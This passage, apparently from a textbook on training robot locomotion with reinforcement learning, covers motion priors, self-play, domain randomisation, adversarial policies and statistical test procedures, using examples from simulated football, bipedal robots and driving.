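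Both of the other rewards fixed this. They tracked speed about equally well, with an average error of 0.06 m/s, but the style reward used 21 to 32% less energy. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot inherited efficient movement from the dog, including the habit of changing gait with speed. That is plausible, but the hand-written terms came from work on a different robot and included only a very small torque penalty, so a better-tuned energy term might have closed the gap. The experiment shows only that a few seconds of motion data can replace one published list of terms.

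Escontrela and colleagues judged the plain policy too violent to try on a real robot. The style policy ran on a real A1, steered through a course with sharp turns, and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. They report no fall rates, and the energy comparison in the table covers only simulation. They also varied friction, mass and motor strength during training and pushed the robot at random, so the successful transfer may not be due to the style reward alone.

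### Football with all three remedies

Football rewards goals, which an untrained agent almost never scores, whereas following a speed command is a short task with a reward at every moment. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) combined recordings, motion primitives and shaped rewards to train teams of two simulated humanoids, each with 56 controllable joints.

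They trained the players in three stages. First, they compressed about an hour and 45 minutes of football motion capture into a decoder that, like Merel and colleagues' module, turns a code of 60 numbers into joint commands. They kept the decoder fixed after that.

In the second stage, separate policies learned four drills (following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target) by choosing codes for the decoder. Each drill had its own shaping terms, such as a reward for running towards the ball in the shooting drill. Liu and colleagues then trained a copy of each drill policy that could not observe the drill's target. These copies, called drill priors, represent dribbling or kicking in general.

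In the third stage, the players learned full matches. They received reward for goals, for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the goal, and a penalty for conceding. A KL penalty also kept them close to a mixture of the four drill priors, Σ β_i μ_i, where μ_i is one prior and β_i its share. The mixture gives every action at least β_i times the probability that μ_i gives it, so

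KL(π ‖ mixture) ≤ KL(π ‖ μ_i) + ln(1/β_i).

With equal shares, a player that dribbles exactly like the dribbling prior incurs a penalty of at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats per decision, however little it resembles the other three. Four separate penalties would instead pull it towards all four skills at once.

Liu and colleagues trained sixteen agents in parallel by having them play matches against one another. At intervals, the weakest agent copied another agent's network and received a slightly altered mix of the two agents' settings. These settings included the weight and discount of every reward term, the shares β_i and the strength of the KL penalty. The agents were ranked by match results, not by shaped reward, so an agent that collected shaping rewards without winning would tend to be replaced. This automates much of the tuning that a designer otherwise does by hand.

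Training took six weeks. During the first day, the players learned to run and get up, and both teammates chased the ball. Later they spread out. By the end, exactly one teammate was near the ball more than 85% of the time, and 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 m, although the reward had no term for passing or spacing.

Liu and colleagues then changed parts of the method, training three populations for each version:

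| Training | Performance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | best | upright running, dribbling and passing |
| Match rewards only for scoring and conceding | very poor | players scored but moved slowly and could not get up after falls |
| No drill priors | poor, and different in each population | two populations rolled along the floor; one ran but fell on the ball and hit it with its hands |
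| Extra rewards for passing and spreading out | good, but worse than the complete method | the ball moved towards the goal about 30% more slowly |

Most of the players trained without drill priors rolled, even though they still used a decoder trained on human football. Motion primitives made each fraction of a second of movement resemble the recordings, but they did not determine how a player should cross the pitch. The extra team rewards described desirable play but still lowered performance. Liu and colleagues think that these rewards conflicted with scoring and that 16 agents were too few to tune so many reward weights.

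The experiment supports the drill priors and the simple shaping terms, but it did not include a version without the decoder, so it does not show how much the motion capture contributed. All the results come from simulation.

### Football on real robots

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues took a similar approach to one-against-one football on real hardware. Their robot, the Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall and has 20 joints. They gave it no recorded human motion to imitate and no motion primitives. The policy set target joint angles 40 times a second, and a motion-capture system around the pitch supplied the positions of the robots and the ball.

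They first trained two skills separately. One policy learned to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. The other learned to get up by reaching poses taken from the robot's pre-programmed get-up routine, which served as a very small demonstration. They then trained a single policy for the whole game, with the relevant skill as its base policy. In each state, training maximised

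(1 − λ) × expected return − λ × KL(policy ‖ skill),

where the skill is scoring if the robot is upright and getting up if it isn't. The weight λ rises towards 1 while the critic predicts a return below a chosen threshold, and falls to zero once the prediction exceeds it. The prior therefore fades as the robot improves, not on a fixed schedule. However, the critic predicts only the reward as written, so this rule would relax the prior just as readily for a successful exploit.

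Without the two skills, the robot rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg when its reward depended only on goals scored and conceded. When the researchers added shaping terms, including a penalty for being on the ground, it got up and stood still. The shaping terms replaced one bad solution with another, while training the skills first avoided both. Liu and colleagues saw similar rolling with a different body, so it is less likely to be a quirk of either project.

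The final policy outperformed the robot's scripted controller in most respects, even though the researchers had tuned the scripted walking and turning on a real robot:

| Skill on the real robot | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning | 0.71 radians per second | 2.85 radians per second |
| Getting up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Kicking from a standing start | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
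| Kicking with a run-up | not possible | 2.77 m/s |

The turning result makes the learned policy look better than it was, because Haarnoja and colleagues left falls out of the average. The learned policy fell in three of 13 trials, while the scripted controller stayed up in all ten. In a test that began with the robot lying on the ground, it got up and scored within ten seconds in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation.

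Hand-written reward terms served two purposes in this project. A reward for forward speed helped the search, and the policy did not learn to score at all without it. This reward was too small to compete with scoring, since at the published weights and discount, running forever is worth about 6 and a goal five seconds away is worth about 134. Other terms protected the hardware. Early policies broke knee gears and leaned so far forward that the real robot toppled, so the researchers penalised high knee torque and rewarded an upright body. Motion recordings would not have shown how much force the gears could take.

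The get-up movement also varied much less than the walking. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that the scripted poses may have steered the policy towards one way of getting up. If so, the prior's influence lasted after its weight fell to zero.

### Varied terrain and self-play instead of priors

All of these projects add knowledge of how to move. An alternative is to make the environment demanding enough that clumsy behaviour fails, so the designer has less to specify. Heess and colleagues at DeepMind argued for this in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017). They trained simulated bodies on courses with hurdles, gaps and other obstacles, rewarding them mainly for moving forward, and the agents learned to run, jump and crouch as the terrain required. The reward still included small penalties on torque and, for the humanoid, an alive bonus. Escontrela and colleagues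 cite the work both as a success in simulation and as an example of the jerky motion that needs correcting. Obstacles penalise falling, but they don't penalise flailing arms that do no harm.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with or against copies of itself, provides variety without a designer having to build it, and the other agents improve as the agent does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Although the policy was trained without human driving data, they report that it outperformed earlier systems on recorded real-world scenarios and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What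 Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the same result as more than 3 million km, which implies an average speed of about 20 km/h.

The method still relies on hand-written rewards for reaching a destination and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses the same three criteria. A car's movements are also more restricted than a humanoid's. Its driver controls little more than steering and speed, so it cannot do anything like a humanoid rolling along the floor. The driving result is therefore weak evidence that self-play alone would give a legged robot a natural gait.

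*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a project that tried the same broad approach as Gigaflow but did not reach its performance. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy trained with a simple reward, no self-play and a thousandth of Gigaflow's data. It scored 93.1 on nuPlan, a standard driving test, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. Enormous scale may matter for rare accidents, but it wasn't necessary for a good score on that test.

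A policy trained only with copies of itself may also adopt conventions that people don't share. The copies can learn, for instance, that the faster car always goes first at a junction, which would endanger a human driver who expects otherwise. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky therefore kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from a small set of human demonstrations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) measured how much such data helps. The table shows how often the trained car caused a collision when driving among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the car ahead.

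| Maps used for self-play | No human data | 30 minutes of human driving | 3 hours of human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | – | – |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | – | – |

With 100 maps, half an hour of human driving data removed about 40% of these collisions. Training on 1,000 maps removed 80% without any human data. A little human data is therefore a good substitute when maps are scarce, but adding maps helped more in this comparison. Three hours of human data reduced collisions less than half an hour did, though this may be partly chance. The published error margins of about one percentage point are what testing on some 2,000 scenarios would produce, so they probably don't include variation between training runs. Collision rates also don't measure whether people can anticipate what the car will do, and making the car easier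 to anticipate is the main reason for adding human data.

For legged robots, the closest test of self-play is a game of tag. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained one policy to play both pursuer and evader with two simulated Unitree G1 humanoids. The program picks opponents more often if the policy still loses to them, weighting each by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the policy beats it. An opponent the policy beats half the time is therefore 25 times as likely to appear as one it beats 90% of the time.

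The pursuer gains 5 points for a tag and the evader loses 5. A player that falls or leaves the arena loses 10. Hogg and colleagues also kept a small penalty at the joint limits and a tiny reward for changes in the distance between the players. The distance reward has the form of a potential with γ = 1, and closing a 10 m gap yields only 0.01 points in total.

The humanoids learned to lunge, dodge and dive without recordings, but they often moved in unusual ways. Hogg and colleagues warn that some of these movements may exploit errors in the contact physics, and acknowledge that a natural gait would still need reward shaping or imitation. Their evidence comes from one training run on flat ground in simulation, and they did not compare the method with imitation or a detailed reward. Playing strength relative to earlier versions levelled off after about 5,000 of more than 40,000 rounds, although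 the agents in the two roles kept finding new ways to beat each other.

Competition removes weaknesses that an opponent can use, but not simulator exploits that help a player win, since both players train in the same faulty physics. It may also make such exploits spread.

### What each remedy needs and leaves unsolved

| Remedy | What it needs | What it corrects | What it leaves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
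| Reward terms and constraints | faults that the simulator can measure | known reward exploits; jerky or wasteful motion | anything no term measures | the agent stands still or finds a new exploit |
| Potential-based shaping | a rough measure of progress | a search that gets stuck | faults in the best policy | a poor potential slows learning |
| Tracking recordings | clips that the body can perform | unnatural motion | commands and stumbles outside the clips | the agent compromises with impossible poses |
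| Style reward | clips that cover the task | unnatural motion; vibration | a wrong task reward | the agent copies only a few clips, or the discriminator becomes too accurate |
| Demonstrations as a head start | successful examples, usually with actions | a success that exploration never finds | exploits that appear later in training | the copied policy drifts into unfamiliar states |
| Motion primitives | written skills, a generator or a motion library | movements outside the set | bad behaviour built from good movements | a necessary movement is missing |
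| Penalty for leaving a base policy | a policy that already behaves acceptably | exploits that the base policy rarely shows | the base policy's own faults | the penalty is too weak, or it blocks improvement |
| Varied terrain and self-play | a fast simulator | weaknesses that terrain or opponents expose | unnatural motion; errors in the physics | training becomes unstable, or agents adopt private conventions |

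None of these remedies fixes the simulator. The style reward kept the A1 from adopting the vibrating gait, but the simulator still had the contact error that let vibration earn reward. If the designer can find such an error, correcting it is safer than relying on a prior to keep the policy from exploiting it.

The remedies combine best when each handles a different part of the problem. In the OP3 project, pre-trained skills made the game learnable, reward terms protected the robot's knees, and it learned to defend through self-play. Two remedies for the same fault can interfere with each other. For example, a strong penalty on joint acceleration would discourage a canter that the style reward encourages.

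### Three worked choices

A team that has a new four-legged robot and an accurate model of it, but no motion data, should start with target joint angles and a short reward like Seo and colleagues', with torque and joint-speed limits as constraints. The first tests should use commands to stand and to walk slowly.

If the robot then walks safely but with an ugly gait, the team can add either a rhythmic generator with limited corrections or a style reward. The generator will impose a particular gait, such as a trot. The style reward is better if the robot has to change gait with speed. A lack of recordings need not rule it out, since the discriminator can learn from motion made by an animator in ordinary 3D software, as Escontrela and colleagues note on their project page. The team should check that the robot can physically perform each clip before training on it. Self-play would be a poor choice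 because races and chases don't reward a quiet, even walk.

**An animated character with many recordings.** An animated character has no hardware to damage, so physics errors matter only if viewers can see them. For a fixed scene, such as a particular backflip, tracking the clip is the most accurate method. For a single task with some freedom, such as walking to wherever the player points, a style reward with a small set of suitable clips is simpler because it needs no labels or planner.

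Motion primitives are worth the extra work for a character that must perform dozens of tasks, because the designer trains the decoder once and reuses it. Problems can still arise, as the football players show, so the designer should train each important skill, such as running upright or carrying an object, in a separate drill and use the resulting policies as priors when combining the skills. Shaping terms should be few and tied to the task, such as a reward for moving towards the ball. To test whether the extra work made the movement look better, people can compare clips of the result with clips from a simpler method.

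If a robot hand is rewarded only for success, the designer should first run the untrained policy a few thousand times and count the successes. If there are any, ordinary reinforcement learning may be enough. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that real robot arms took two to four hours to learn simple tasks such as opening a door, and that demonstrations can shorten this time.

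If no demonstrations exist, the designer should collect about 25 and train with DAPG. For a simulated hand learning to use a hammer, this was several times faster than training with a detailed reward. It also lets the designer keep a success reward, which is hard to exploit. When a person can't demonstrate the task, hand-written skills can make the agent more likely to succeed by chance, or potential-based shaping can reward progress without rewarding the same progress repeatedly.

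A success reward does not limit force, so a policy that slightly crushes the object or strains a finger can still earn the full reward. The designer should add constraints on torque and contact force before the policy runs on a real hand. The success signal can also be wrong. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a robot learning from camera images may need a separate vision system to determine whether it has succeeded, and any mistake that system makes will corrupt the reward.

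## Testing whether the behaviour is robust

A robot that walks well in its training simulator may still fall when the floor is slippery or its battery is heavier than usual, whichever remedies the designer chooses. Engineers therefore have to test the finished policy under conditions that differ from training.

### Why policies are brittle

Training improves a policy only in the states the agent visits, and most simulations produce a narrow range of states. The robot usually has the same body in every episode, starts in nearly the same pose and meets the same few disturbances. The network still outputs joint targets outside this range, but it has not been trained to make them sensible there.

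Bora trained a simulated humanoid to walk with its arms fixed in place. When one arm was out to the side, its weight put a steady sideways load on the hips, and the humanoid tipped further and further until it fell after two seconds. To correct this, Bora moved the arms in varied ways during training and included their positions and speeds in the policy's inputs.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured how much starting poses matter. They used simple simulated bodies from a standard test set, including a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper that move in a vertical plane. They trained some policies from a single starting pose and others from random joint angles, then tested all of them from random angles. The table gives their average returns.

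| Body | Share of joint range used in the test | Trained from one pose | Trained from the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 30% | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker | 70% | 61 | 1,256 |
| Walker | 100% | 10 | 585 |
| Hopper | 30% | 761 | 1,358 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 100% | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| "Half-cheetah" | 100% | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The walker earned a reward of 2,459 from its usual starting pose. When its starting angles varied over 30% of the joint range, it earned about three quarters less, whereas a policy trained on that range earned only 4% less. With the full range, even a policy trained on it did poorly, probably because some starting poses make a fall unavoidable.

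Reda and colleagues suggest that the ant and the half-cheetah are less sensitive because they settle into similar positions wherever they start. This explanation fits the half-cheetah, but the ant trained from one starting pose still earned only about half as much reward as the ant trained on the full range of starting poses.

### How the environment's settings affect training

A policy can also depend on settings that seem like technical details. Reda and colleagues changed several of these and retrained each policy ten times:

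| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Time between decisions | The walker and hopper learned best with a decision at every simulator step, the ant with one every two steps, and a humanoid with one every three or four |
| Time limits | Treating a time limit as an interruption, not a true ending, improved learning, especially for the ant and half-cheetah |
| Alive bonus | The walker learned best with a bonus of 1 per step; without a bonus it fell forwards, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without stepping |
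| Type of action | Target joint angles often gave faster early learning than torques but sometimes a lower final return |
| Inputs | Joint positions helped the humanoid learn faster, and removing contact information lowered the ant's return; neither change made much difference to the walker |

The result for target angles differs from that of Peng and van de Panne, whose characters imitated a reference gait. Reda and colleagues think the results differ because a reference supplies good default angles, and because the designers of these test tasks had tuned the tasks for torques. A policy that sets target angles can also stand still by repeating the same output, so it can easily collect the alive bonus.

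These experiments used one learning algorithm, TD3, and fairly simple bodies, so the best settings may not carry over to a real robot. But they show that a policy's success can depend on choices researchers often don't report.

### Why one training run is not enough

The random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, determines the network's starting values and the random actions the network tries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a half-cheetah ten times with identical settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and found significantly different average learning curves. A reader could have concluded that the two curves came from different algorithms. This was one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it shows that five runs can mislead but not how often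 they do.

Results also depend on the code. Three implementations of the same algorithm, with the same settings, produced average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah.

Seeds still matter in more recent work. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, includes a check with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the uncertainty was too large to rank the learning methods. On average, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A small spread between a few runs is therefore weak evidence that training is reliable.

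Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but doesn't make it robust. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies, while final returns across different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of the mean.

Policies trained only on demonstrations also vary between training seeds. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested a robot arm controlled by SmolVLA, a network that takes camera images and written instructions. With 50 demonstrations, policies trained from four seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials, a wider spread than chance alone would usually produce. With 200 demonstrations, the seeds differed mainly in how often the arm failed to start moving (8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 trials). Once it started, its success rates were similar. An engineer therefore learns more from recording how each trial failed than from the success rate.

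### Training in many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation widens the range of conditions in training. Tan and colleagues used these ranges for the Minitaur:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% of the measured value |
| Inertia | 50–150% of the estimated value |
| Motor strength | 80–120% |
| Friction between feet and floor | 0.5–1.25 |
| Delay between a movement and the policy's response | 0–40 ms |
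| Time between decisions | 3–20 ms |
| Battery voltage | 14.0–16.8 V |
| Constant error in the tilt sensor | up to 0.05 radians either way |

The researchers took the robot apart to weigh its pieces, so they could keep the range for mass narrow. They had only estimated the inertia, so they gave it a wider range. They also pushed the simulated robot every 1.2 seconds with a force of 130 to 220 N.

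Training then maximises the average return over all these simulated worlds, which can make the policy too risky or too cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns 100 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery one, while a slow gait earns 80 on both. Training favours the fast gait as long as fewer than 20% of the floors are slippery. At 5%, the fast gait averages 95, although the robot falls on every slippery floor. At 50%, it averages only 50, so training favours the slow gait and the robot walks slowly even where it could safely go faster.

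Tan and colleagues measured this loss of performance. Across simulated worlds with different physical parameters, policies trained with randomisation had returns that varied less but were lower on average. When they varied only the inertia, the policy trained without randomisation had the higher peak return but could lose much of that return as the inertia moved away from the training value.

Tan and colleagues found that randomisation helped on the real robot only after they had modelled the motors and delays accurately. With the original simulator, policies trained with random pushes performed well in simulation but poorly on the robot. Using fewer inputs also helped on the robot. Policies that received 12 measurements did better in simulation than those that received four measurements of tilt and rotation, but worse on the robot. Tan and colleagues think this is because a policy with more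 inputs is more likely to receive combinations that did not occur in training.

### What theory promises

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked how much return a policy trained with domain randomization can lose in the real world. They defined this gap as the best possible real-world return minus the return the policy gets there.

Suppose training uses M simulated worlds, each equally often, and one of them matches reality. Suppose also that some policy exists whose gap is at most C in every world. Training selects the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any one world is at most

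M × C.

To make C small, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that uses its experience during an episode to learn how the current world behaves. They prove that the total gap over H decisions grows roughly in proportion to √H, so quadrupling the length of an episode about doubles the total gap and halves the gap per decision. If every pair of worlds differs clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows much more slowly, in proportion to a power of log H.

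This requires a policy with memory, because the robot has to infer the friction or mass from what has happened so far. In the two-gait example, a robot with memory could take a few careful steps and then choose the gait that suits the floor.

The result also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. A robot that can't get up after a fall breaks this assumption, and its loss can then grow in proportion to H.

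When friction or mass varies over a continuous range, the bound also requires the policy's return to change smoothly near the real values. The bound is then inversely proportional to the probability that training draws a world close to the real one. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten independent parameters, that probability falls by a factor of about 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the guarantee weakens by the same factor. Actual performance need not fall as far, but this is a good reason to measure parameters before randomising them.

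### Choosing the ranges

Designers usually set the randomisation ranges by hand, but a search can improve them. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, trained the hopper and walker in one simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for reality. A search that used the test returns to adjust the ranges improved performance by 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, averaged over five seeds. The starting ranges used the same variance for every parameter, so the search would probably have gained less over ranges set by a knowledgeable designer.

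In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) use a real machine to choose the ranges over which simulation parameters are randomized. They train a policy with one set of ranges, run it several times on the machine and record the return. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the return from the ranges, and use it to choose the next set. The model needs about five to ten trained policies before its predictions become useful.

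Running real-world trials is practical for the pendulum and robot arm that were tested, but harder for a legged robot that may damage itself in each failed trial. These trials also become part of training, so the engineer needs new ones for the final test.

### A test procedure

A thorough test of a walking robot has six steps:

1. Train the policy with at least five seeds, and with more if the results vary widely.
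2. Freeze each policy and switch off exploration noise.
3. Push the robot at random moments, from several directions and with increasing force.
4. Change its mass, the friction and the delay, separately and together, to the ends of the training ranges and slightly beyond.
5. Train an adversary to make the robot fail.
6. Test the policy on the real robot, with a safety line at first.

The simulated tests should include a smaller physics timestep and a second simulator. PhySA's smoother walking, for example, largely disappeared in other simulators. The simulated return is a poor guide to robustness because training selects for errors that increase the return.

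Exploration noise has to be off during testing because it can make a failed policy look successful, as it did in Bora's leg-lift experiment. The training log recorded the foot as raised, but it was still carrying about 360 N, roughly half the robot's weight.

For the fourth step, Tan and colleagues tested ten evenly spaced values of each parameter while keeping the others fixed. This shows which parameter causes a failure but misses failures caused only by combinations. For example, a robot may cope with a slippery floor or a 40 ms delay but not with both.

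### Pushes at random moments

In Bora's first push test, 88% of the simulated robots fell after a sideways push that changed their speed by 0.5 m/s, but only 50% fell after a 2.0 m/s push from the same side, which looked impossible.

The program had started all the robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once, so every robot was at about the same point in its stride. If p(φ) is the probability of falling when the push arrives at point φ, this test measures p at a single point φ₀. The engineer wants the average over the whole stride, which lasts P seconds:

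(1/P) ∫₀^P p(φ) dφ.

Adding more robots doesn't help because they all receive the push at φ₀. It only makes the wrong number more precise.

Bora corrected the test by choosing a random time for each robot's push within a one-second window, which was longer than a stride. Bora then combined the results for four directions:

| Change in speed | Falls while walking | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
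| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

Stronger pushes now caused more falls, as expected, and an apparent difference between left and right disappeared. These figures cover four directions while the earlier ones cover one side, so timing alone does not explain the drop from 88% to 3%. The training pushes went up to 0.5 m/s, and the fall rate while walking rose ninefold when the push was twice as strong.

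Combining results from different push directions can hide a weakness. If a robot always falls when pushed from one of eight directions and never from the others, its overall fall rate is only 12.5%. One of Bora's test programs reported the strongest push that the robot survived in any direction, although it fell in 38% of trials from another direction. A claim that the robot withstands a push from every side has to be based on the results from the worst direction.

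### How averaging hid a missing skill

Averaging also explains how the leg lift of Bora's humanoid passed every check with a 59° error at the hip. Suppose one of n joints misses by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. Then

average error ≤ ρe/n + ε.

The hip missed by 1.03 radians for about 30% of the motion. Averaged across ten joints, this added only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.03 radians to the error, well under the limit of 0.25. With typical errors of 0.04 radians elsewhere, the hip could have missed by 7 radians, more than a full turn, for as long and still passed.

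Curricula, which make training harder as a robot improves, can also weaken skills it has already learned. Bora's program did not save the difficulty level with the policy, so when the next stage of training began, the highest commanded speed fell from 1.7 to 1.0 m/s and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. The robot no longer practised walking fast, but the training scores did not reveal this because the task had become easier. Engineers should therefore compare versions of a policy on a fixed set of tests.

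### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Random tests can miss a rare but serious weakness. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) by training opponents against simulated humanoids that had already learned their games through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line.

Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker with PPO, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker, without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

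To find out why, they hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of games against the new blocker, although it did worse against the ordinary one. The new blocker had been winning by giving the runner inputs that made it act badly. Unfamiliar inputs alone did not have this effect, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

Training the runner further against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both blockers reduced this problem but did not remove it. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found blockers that beat the retrained runners at least as often as before. These blockers won by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have removed the original weakness but not others. Gleave and colleagues suggest training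 against a growing collection of adversaries, but they did not test this.

Engineers can use the same method for a robot that has no opponent. The adversary chooses when and where to push, or sets the friction, and earns reward when the robot falls. Engineers have to limit its force because a strong enough push will topple any robot. The robot may still have weaknesses even if the adversary fails to make it fall.

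### How many trials a claim needs

A robot that never falls in a test may still have a substantial fall rate. If it falls with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no falls in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a fall | Highest plausible fall rate |
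|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Tan and colleagues' best policies kept their balance in all nine real-world runs. This is encouraging, but nine runs are too few to rule out falls in more than a quarter of attempts. The uncertainty is larger still because the runs came from only three policies, chosen from 100 by their returns in simulation.

A rule of no falls also rejects some good robots. A robot that falls once in 1,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of falling at least once in 299. Allowing one fall in 473 trials gives the same 1% limit and rejects this robot only 8% of the time.

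Comparing two policies takes more trials. An engineer needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fall rates of 5% and 10%.

The trials must also vary conditions that could change the outcome, such as the timing of a push within the stride. If the simulator is deterministic, repeating the same push at the same point three hundred times shows no more than doing it once. Many trials of a single policy can show that it is fit for use, but supporting a claim about the training method also requires training policies from several random seeds.

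### Acceptance criteria

An agent can earn a high return with the wrong behaviour, so return alone is not a sufficient test. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that curled up and flailed instead of swimming, yet its learning curve looked like successful training. It earned a return of about 130, higher than the average for one of the learning algorithms they tested on that task.

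Acceptance criteria should therefore use measurements that were not in the training reward. The examples below are for a robot trained with a reward like ANYmal's. Their limits are illustrative, and the right ones depend on where the robot will work.

| Purpose | Measurement | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Distance from the intended end point after a 20-second course | under 0.5 m in 95% of runs |
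| Task | Distance moved during 20 seconds of standing | under 0.3 m |
| Motion quality | Energy used per metre | no more than 10% above the existing controller |
| Motion quality | Difference between the average torques of the left and right legs | under 5% on level ground |
| Motion quality | People's choices between unlabelled clips | at least as popular as the existing controller |
| Robustness | Falls after a 0.5 m/s push from the worst direction | at most one in 473 trials |
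| Robustness | Falls at the limits of mass, friction and delay | at most one in 473 trials for each combination |
| Robustness | Falls on the real robot | none in 59 trials |

The engineer should set the limits before seeing the results and check that they are achievable. Bora once required a foot to stay off the ground for 50% of the leg's swing, although the foot was off the ground for only 30% of the swing in the reference motion at the size then in use. Running the existing controller through the same tests would reveal many such mistakes.

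If a policy fails a test, the designer may add the failed measurement to the reward and retrain, but the next test then needs to measure the same property in a different way. For example, after adding a penalty for uneven leg torques, the designer could test gait symmetry by comparing how long the left and right feet stay on the ground.
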